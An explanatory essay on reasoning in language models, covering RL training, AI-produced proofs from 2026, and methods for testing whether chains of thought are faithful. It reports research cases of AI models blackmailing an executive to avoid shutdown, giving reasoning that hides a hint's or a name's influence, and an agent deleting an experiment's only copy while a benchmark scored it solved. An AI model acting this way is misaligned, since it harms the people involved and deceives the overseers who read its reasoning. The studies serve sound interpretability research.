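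During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Partway through, the algebra in one response broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The chains of thought were often hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on a small set of readable examples before the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training after it.

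Not all of the growth in response length is useful reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the training algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong response by its length. A long wrong response is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, which encourages longer wrong answers. They also found that DeepSeek's pretrained model already wrote "aha" phrases before any reinforcement learning.

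A model's habits before reasoning training seem to strongly affect how much it improves. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model, which already sometimes checked its work and backtracked, improved far more than the Llama model. When the researchers first showed the Llama model examples of these habits, it caught up. The examples worked even if their final answers were wrong, which suggests that the habit of backtracking mattered more than the correctness of the solutions.

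### New ability or better use of an old one

If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and that problem contributes nothing to the update. The training signal therefore comes from problems the model already solves some of the time, which raises the question of whether the training adds anything new.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning enables models to solve problems that the pretrained models they came from cannot. They used pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better at *k* = 1, but as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds, the pretrained models caught up and then usually overtook them.

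A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained model scores 2 per cent on average and the trained model scores 70 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only 70 per cent of them. Training has made the model much more reliable on most problems but has removed some of the variety in its attempts that occasionally led to solutions to the rest.

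Yue and colleagues also found that the pretrained models assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time mostly made existing reasoning paths easier to sample. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

One reply is that pass@*k* counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read chains for some of the hardest problems. For most of those problems, they found that the pretrained model had produced at least one sound solution. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025),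 used a language model to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, the trained model kept its lead on the AIME even at large *k*.

Another reply is that the early experiments were too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were greatest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. The pattern that Yue and colleagues described appeared again on some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well.

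The two sides are partly arguing about what counts as a "new" ability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a pretrained model could in principle write any text, including a correct proof of anything provable. Saying that it "already had" an ability is therefore informative only if we also say how many attempts it gets. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, so on a problem with no answer key, a model that is right 70 per cent of the time is far more useful than one that is right at least once in 256 attempts.

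The evidence from 2025 supports Yue and colleagues' view that short training on familiar kinds of problem mainly makes good chains of thought more likely. ProRL is a counterexample to the stronger claim that reasoning training can never give a model abilities it lacked at the start. A model can also learn a method on problems it sometimes solves, then use it on problems it had never solved.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

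School and competition problems have known answers, but in the autumn of 2026 AI models produced results that nobody had found before. This raises the question of how much of each result came from the model's text and how much came from everything else involved.

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). They contained 377 results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. So it made publishable progress on roughly one problem in eleven. People supplied the list of problems and the prompts, but in most cases they didn't steer the work. (A single prompt only limits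 what people typed. It doesn't limit how much the model wrote afterwards, or how often it could use tools.)

About 45 per cent of the papers in the release came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to verify each step. Without such code, readers have to find any mistakes themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

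The most important result in the release was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the famous conjecture about prime numbers. Quanta Magazine reports that human experts were able to work through the proof and found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques it partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People had developed the ideas, but the model discovered that they fit together. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers makes the same distinction about an earlier OpenAI result, observing that the model had used difficult mathematics by humans but that no human should get the credit for the solution.

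Humans were even less involved in discovering a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than that, on October 16 and with no human input.

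An algorithm also needs a proof that it works and is as fast as intended. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI had separately refuted the hypothesis and released a Lean-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The conclusion that fast algorithms for 3-SAT exist therefore doesn't depend on any one model's text.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself involved much more human direction. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the tightest possible estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. In August 2026, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude to try seriously to prove it. The model failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros of a certain function satisfy the hypothesis, and the model raised that minimum to 67.2 per cent.

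On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had noticed that two very different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the analogous situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, one construction in the proof chains together many copies of a standard operation, and Claude proposed a chain length so bold that he expected it to astonish other mathematicians.

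Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, since an exceptional mathematician shaped the work over months. Quanta Magazine also writes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide. That is a fair reading of Alpöge's account, but the failed attempt in August is weaker support for it than it might seem, because more than the guidance changed between that attempt and the proof. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with one of the results that OpenAI announced on October 6. The 3-SAT algorithm shows that AI doesn't always need a guide.

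The proof convinced mathematicians because it was checked in Lean. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates is more than all the Lean that humans have ever written. His informal outline didn't help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine that it read "like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code was a reason to take it seriously.

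Checking it meant answering several separate questions, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end is exactly the one in Mathlib, and not something easier with the same name.
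- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. The mathematicians Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT both ran their checks with the coding agent Claude Code, so Claude had a part in the checking too. But the agent only started the programs and collected the output. The checkers produced the verdict, and they give the same answer whoever runs them.

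A model's text can thus be correct but almost useless as an explanation. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves the same theorems. He has also been writing an account for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His November 22 draft is 265 pages long and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove, relying on the Lean code to complete their proofs.

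## When the answer is settled, and whether the written reasoning settles it

The accuracy gains from written steps are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the steps in a particular chain of thought decided its answer. A model could have settled on the answer before writing anything and then written steps that lead to it. Researchers test for this in four main ways, which measure different things and whose results sometimes seem to contradict each other.

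### Four ways to test a chain of thought

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) follows a reasoning model as it works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four binary digits, so the model was at first moving towards an answer of 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. The model began to convert the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence. It got 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. It then noticed the conflict with 20, rechecked its arithmetic and worked out where the 20 had come from.

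A researcher gets a forced answer by cutting the chain after some sentence, adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recording what the model writes next. Doing this after every sentence tracks the model's answer through the chain. But the answer a model gives when interrupted can differ from the one it would reach by continuing to reason. Right after sentence 13, the model has only begun the conversion, so a forced answer at that point doesn't show how important the sentence is.

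A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, someone might predict a chess player's next move from their expression, but changing the expression wouldn't change the move. The probe may also be detecting a feature of the question that tends to go with one answer, rather than a decision the model has made.

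Steering tests for causal influence. The researcher averages the activations for examples that end in "yes" and for those that end in "no", and adds the difference to the activations during a new run:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}})$$

Here *h* is the original activation, the two μ are the averages, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. If this changes more answers than an equally large push in a random direction, the activations along that line influence the answer. But researchers usually add the vector at every token, including those that state the answer, so the push may affect the answer without working through the reasoning. A strong push can also damage the model's computation. If steering fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong vector.

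Resampling leaves the activations alone. The researcher cuts the chain just before a sentence and lets the model write, say, 100 new continuations to the end. Another 100 continuations start just after the original sentence. Bogdan and colleagues define the sentence's importance as the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid S_i)\,\big]$$

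$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ its replacement. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. If a model would be right 30 per cent of the time without a sentence and 80 per cent with it, the divergence is about 0.58.

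Resampling captures the influence of sentence 13 because the model can finish the conversion. But it takes a lot of compute and can detect influence only where the outcome varies. *Thought Anchors* used ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

### Looking ahead one token at a time

A model that outputs one token at a time can still plan beyond the next token. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by giving Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word without much forethought. But according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they found it working on words that rhyme with "grab it" as early as the break between the lines. When they suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a line ending in "habit"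 instead, so the planned word was influencing the line as well as being detectable inside the model.

One of the researchers gives a smaller example in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To write "An" and not "A", it must already have worked out that the next word starts with a vowel. Pretraining penalizes a model for predicting the wrong article, so even training a model to predict one token at a time rewards looking further ahead.

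Producing one token at a time doesn't rule out planning, because a model can compute more at each step than the token it outputs. But these examples don't show how far ahead models can plan. "Rabbit" is only seven words after the line break, and planning a long calculation may need more sequential work than a single pass can do.

### Decisions that are readable before the first step

If a model can prepare a rhyme before writing the line, it might also prepare an answer before writing the reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for such answers in five small models that had instruction tuning but no reasoning training. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism (for example, an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima). A probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think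 step by step:", before the model had written anything.

The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC was at least 0.98 for anachronisms and for questions about acceptable behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for questions about sport. It was lowest for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, and written steps also improved accuracy the most on that task.

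Replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis usually left the answer unchanged, as one would expect if the answer was already there. But replacing it with a subtly wrong argument for the opposite answer overturned between 52 and 78 per cent of correct answers on the anachronism questions, depending on the model. So the models didn't need written reasoning to answer these questions, but bad reasoning often changed their answers.

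Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering in random directions did. Sometimes the steered model made up a fact to support the new answer. For example, when asked about a sentence in which Lionel Messi plays basketball, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it. One model stated that limes are the cheapest fruit, then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

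Cox and colleagues take the second kind of case as evidence that the answer can bypass the text. That is possible, but they were still adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, so, as they acknowledge, they may have influenced the final token directly. A language model also classified 108 of 200 randomly sampled chains from the flipped cases as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Steering therefore seems to have muddled the reasoning in many cases, as well as redirecting it.

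Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a tool, and found early signals of the decision. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. The probes became less accurate early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The initial reading matched the final one more than 80 per cent of the time, though it changed in a fair number of cases.

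Some of this early signal may come from the prompt itself. In the When2Call benchmark, the list of available tools can be empty, and a probe could predict "no call" from that alone. Steering is therefore the more important test. It reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, whereas a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. At the strongest settings, the rates ranged from 11 per cent, when suppressing GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls on When2Call, to 79 per cent, when inducing calls from the same model on the other benchmark.

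When steering reversed a decision, the text that followed often justified the new one. In one example, a user asked the model to play "baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it described the same problem, then wrote that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. In another example, the researchers suppressed a tool call for finding a hair salon in Pleasanton. The model then wrote about whether the user should have named the state, and ended up asking for more information. In other cases, steering didn't change the decision, though the model wrote a much longer chain of reasoning.

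Steering reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote reasoning than when it answered directly, for example 62 against 29 per cent for inducing tool calls on When2Call. This complicates the idea that these models decide first and reason afterwards, because reasoning that had no effect on the decision shouldn't make it easier to change. The written reasoning may have helped the steering change the model's action. The longer response may also have contributed, since it gives the researchers more tokens at which to add the steering vector.

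### Where the text changes the answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared how two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, handle easy and hard questions. They tracked each chain of thought with probes, forced answers, and a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether that text had reached an answer. They call the reasoning performative if a probe can detect the answer long before the second model can find it in the text, because the text then doesn't show how confident the reasoning model is.

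The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that mostly test recall. Probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three measures started near chance and rose together. In DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the rates at which the probe and the reader gained accuracy was 0.417 on the easy set and 0.012 on the hard one. The difference between the sets was smaller in GPT-OSS, where the gap was 0.435 on the easy set and 0.227 on the hard one.

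On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe on DeepSeek-R1 gave one answer over 90 per cent confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. On a question about printing in Python 3, the model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

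Phrases like "wait" could be part of the performance, since reinforcement learning makes them common. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations about twice as often per step in responses where the probe wasn't confident throughout as in those where it was. This suggests that the phrases partly track real uncertainty, although the latter responses also contained plenty of them. Reconsiderations didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's reading. They tended to follow a shift in DeepSeek-R1 on the easy questions, but to precede one in GPT-OSS.

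Multiple-choice questions have an answer that a model can recall, so *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied choices of action instead. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b moved through a 9 × 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each turn, it wrote its reasoning and then moved left, right, up or down. The researchers forced a choice at many points along the way.

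Early in the reasoning, the average probability of the action that the model eventually took was 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. In the last quarter it was 0.92. The median commitment point, after which the forced answer no longer changed, was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The preferred action changed six times on average before that point. The probability rose nearly as much in text that came before the first mention of a chosen action, so the model wasn't just repeating a decision it had already written down.

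Okcu and colleagues then took reasoning from one position in the grid and pasted it after the prompt for another, where the model had chosen a different action. The forced choice mostly followed the pasted reasoning, with an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 for its action and 0.13 to 0.17 for the action the model had originally chosen for that prompt. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second most probable action switched the choice every time when the probability of the eventual action was still below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when it was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10 per cent of cases.

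Changing activations had much less effect. A probe could measure how firmly the model had decided from the last dozen reasoning tokens, but a steering vector at the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no better than a random vector. This is a good example of readable information that doesn't control behaviour, although the probe measured the firmness of the decision, not which action the model had chosen. In three other cases, the model correctly reported, when asked, that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

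### Differences between tasks, models and methods

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of question. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They forced an answer after every sentence on four kinds of task.

| Task | Chains in which the forced answer never changed |
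|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with mostly numeric answers | 8–31% |

The ranges show variation across models. Choosing a tool often means matching a request to a description. A single pass can do this, unlike most calculations, so the early tool-call decisions in *Therefore I am. I Think* seem to reflect the task more than a general rule about reasoning models.

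A question's difficulty also depends on which model is answering. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, probes on the largest model could predict answers to the recall questions almost immediately. Probes on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The large model could probably retrieve many answers that the small one had to derive.

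Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that when a model settled on its answer depended more on the model family than on task difficulty. They looked for the single sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its answer. On average, that sentence came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. The apparent contradiction with *Reasoning Theater* may come from the choice of questions. The researchers left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the easy cases on which *Reasoning Theater* found early answers.

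The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to a set of competition problems, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The smooth average curve in the grid-world study doesn't rule out similar jumps, since sudden changes at different times also average out to a gradual rise. But the average of six changes of answer per decision suggests that choosing a move involved more switching between answers than solving an equation did.

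Scalena and colleagues also tested which part of the text mattered by altering numbers in it. When they corrupted 20 per cent of the numbers up to the crucial sentence, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs. When they did the same to the later text, it stayed the same in 95 per cent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the early text, because the researchers also removed everything after the crucial sentence when they corrupted the early part, whereas a model reading a corrupted ending still had the correct working before it. Corrupting half the numbers in the later text changed 28 per cent of answers, so that text had some effect.

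A commitment point can also be identified only in hindsight. Suppose a person adds up a bill, gets the right total and then checks it twice. If we asked for an answer at each stage, it would stay the same after the first addition, and the checks would look like wasted effort. Yet they would have changed the total if it had been wrong. The same applies to Datta and colleagues' finding that 32 to 67 per cent of reasoning tokens on three very hard benchmarks came after the last change of answer. Stopping early can save a lot of computation with a small loss of accuracy, but that doesn't mean the model could have predicted that its checks would find nothing.

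Forced answers and resampling give different results about which sentences matter. In *Thought Anchors*, forced answers shifted most after calculations, but under resampling, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence. Once the plan is to convert 66666 to decimal, the model will nearly always do the arithmetic, so a particular line of arithmetic adds little. The plan has more influence, even though the forced answer doesn't change until later.

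It is still unclear whether reasoning training leads models to make more of their decisions in the text. Cox and colleagues tried their method on one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The probes were mostly weaker than in the other models, and steering had hardly any effect. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the written steps. But steering also failed on this model in the grid-world study, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because its architecture calls for a different technique. Both failures may have occurred because gpt-oss-20b is hard to steer by these methods, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

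### Why hand-edited reasoning can mislead

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why rewriting a sentence of a model's reasoning can give the wrong impression of whether the text matters. In the paper's scenario, the model plays an email assistant that a company is about to shut down. The emails also reveal that the executive in charge is having an affair, and some models threaten to expose him.

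The researchers took chains of thought that led to blackmail and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences they wrote themselves had little effect on how often the model then blackmailed. Sentences from other models, or from the same model in a different context, did little better. The researchers also had the model continue the chain from the same point many times and kept the continuations that expressed the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

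A handwritten sentence can be out of place in the surrounding text, and the model may ignore it or write something that overrides it. A weak effect then shows that the model rejected that sentence, but is little evidence of whether doubt matters when it arises in the model's own reasoning. Resampled sentences aren't perfectly controlled either, because one that expresses doubt may also begin a new plan, which makes it hard to tell whether the doubt or the plan changed the outcome.

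The grid-world study also used inserted sentences, and there they were very effective. This is probably because Okcu and colleagues forced an answer immediately after the insertion, so the model couldn't reconsider. Cox and colleagues also forced an answer right after their wrong arguments. Such experiments show that the text just before the answer strongly influences it, but they don't show how often the model would have recovered if it had kept writing.

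If researchers delete a sentence, the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. If the answer then stays the same, the idea may have been unimportant, or it may have been so central that the model kept returning to it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until an idea stayed out of the rest of the chain, and counted the attempts. Removing planning sentences this way had some of the larger effects.

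Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Their absence hardly changed the decision, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, a change from 50 to 53 per cent would give a divergence of about 0.002. The stated motive seems to have had very little effect on what the models did next, as far as one can tell from the text. A motive could still be present in the activations and affect the decision without depending on those sentences.

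### Whether the text gives the real reasons

A chain of thought is faithful if it gives a true account of how the model reached its answer. Whether it is faithful is a separate question from whether it influences the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave reasons for (A) without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues measured the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged hints they had used, and found that it was often below 20 per cent.

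Macar and colleagues tested whether a model given a hint takes the hinted answer and makes up the reasoning. They used multiple-choice questions that came with a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong option. They picked 40 questions on which the remark led the model to choose that option, and for each one a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. Then they removed the remark from the prompt, pasted in the first part of the chain and let the model finish it 100 times.

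The more of the chain they pasted in, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The professor was no longer in the prompt, so the influence had to come through the pasted text. It usually built up over many sentences, with no obvious point where the argument went wrong. Models that had seen the hint also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check, and these effects accumulate.

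This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfaithful reasoning has no effect on the answer. The text led the model to the answer but left out one of the reasons the model reasoned that way. Other unfaithful chains may work differently, since the experiment included only questions on which the hint was effective. The "baby Shark" example looks much more like the model choosing an answer first and justifying it afterward.

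Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. They gave it identical résumés under different names and compared its reasoning for Black women and White men. The model hardly ever mentions race or gender in such decisions, but the names changed how often it made certain other points, such as that an applicant was overqualified. On average across eight résumés, these differences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. Someone checking a single chain of thought might find every sentence reasonable, because the bias only becomes visible when one compares many chains.

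## How a model's own errors affect what it writes next

In the experiments with hints and résumés, small influences built up because each sentence drew on the ones before it. Ordinary mistakes can build up the same way. If a model writes a wrong number early in a calculation, the number stays in the context, where every later step can use it.

### The argument that long answers must fail

At a New York University debate in March 2023, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that autoregressive models are "doomed" for this reason. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

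$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 0.01, the chance of success is 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.007 at 500. Halving the error rate only about doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success. The slide text in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to Brown University (2026), LeCun still sees language models as essentially a dead end, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build systems that also learn from images, video and other data.

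The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three:

- The error rate is constant, the same at every position.
- Errors are independent of each other.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so one wrong step spoils the whole answer.

In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether an answer that starts to go wrong might return to the truth, since the training data contains so much of it. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts that people could write. This separate argument gives a reason to expect errors on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't imply exponential decay.

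A constant error rate is the easiest assumption to reject. A model is very unlikely to go wrong after "So long and thanks for all the", and much more likely to go wrong at the result of a long multiplication. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore propose a formula with two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

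Here *k* is the number of key tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on knowledge of the world. Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which 5 to 10 per cent of tokens are key. A 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens has a 40 per cent chance of being correct if only the key tokens carry a 1 per cent risk of error, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token carries that risk. But if key tokens remain 9 per cent of the text however long it gets, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or levels off. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

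If *e* is the probability of an error at a step given that every earlier step was correct, the formula (1 − *e*)^*n* for the chance of *n* correct steps follows from the chain rule, without assuming that errors are independent. The formula can be wrong when *e* is estimated as an average over whole runs, because errors may cluster. Suppose runs of 100 steps contain one error on average, but the errors come in bursts of ten. Then about 90 per cent of runs contain no errors, compared with the 37 per cent that the formula gives.

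LeCun's argument depends most on its third assumption, that a model cannot recover from errors. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got 71 per cent of its competition problems right with responses thousands of tokens long. If a typical response had 5,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would require an error rate of about one token in 15,000. Either damaging errors are that rare, or the model repairs some of them. Arbuzov and colleagues credit an early version of this objection to the writer Gwern, who argued in 2023 that a model can write a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

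### What changes when errors can be undone

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state chain, in which the text is either on track or off track. At each step, text that is on track goes off with probability *e*, and text that is off track returns with probability *r*. If $q_t$ is the probability of being on track after *t* steps, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-e)\,q_t + r\,(1-q_t), \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad q^* = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

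With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.2, a stretch on track lasts 100 steps on average and a stretch off track lasts 5, so the model is on track about 95 per cent of the time (100/105), at step 500 as well as at step 50. If *r* is only 0.001, the model is on track 9 per cent of the time in the long run. With *r* = 0, the chain reduces to LeCun's formula.

Recovery doesn't make error-free runs more common. With *e* = 0.01, the chance of getting through 500 steps without an error is still 0.7 per cent. So the right formula depends on whether a task tolerates temporary errors.

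Many tasks allow errors to be corrected along the way, because only the final result counts. In the hexadecimal example, the model was heading for an answer of 20 binary digits before it corrected itself to 19, and the earlier mistake doesn't count against it. A programmer can fix a function that fails its tests before anyone uses it, and a mathematician can throw away a failed proof attempt.

Some tasks don't let a model undo its errors, because each step takes effect immediately. A bank transfer or a move in a chess tournament can't be taken back, and a simultaneous interpreter's listeners hear a wrong word before the interpreter can correct it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the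 only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The two-state chain shows only what recovery would achieve. Experiments are needed to determine whether models find their own mistakes often enough for *r* to be large.

### How accuracy per step turns into length

The formula that LeCun uses to argue for pessimism can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write *p* for the accuracy of a single step and ask how many steps a model can complete with a probability of success *s*. Solving $p^H = s$ for the length *H* gives

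$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

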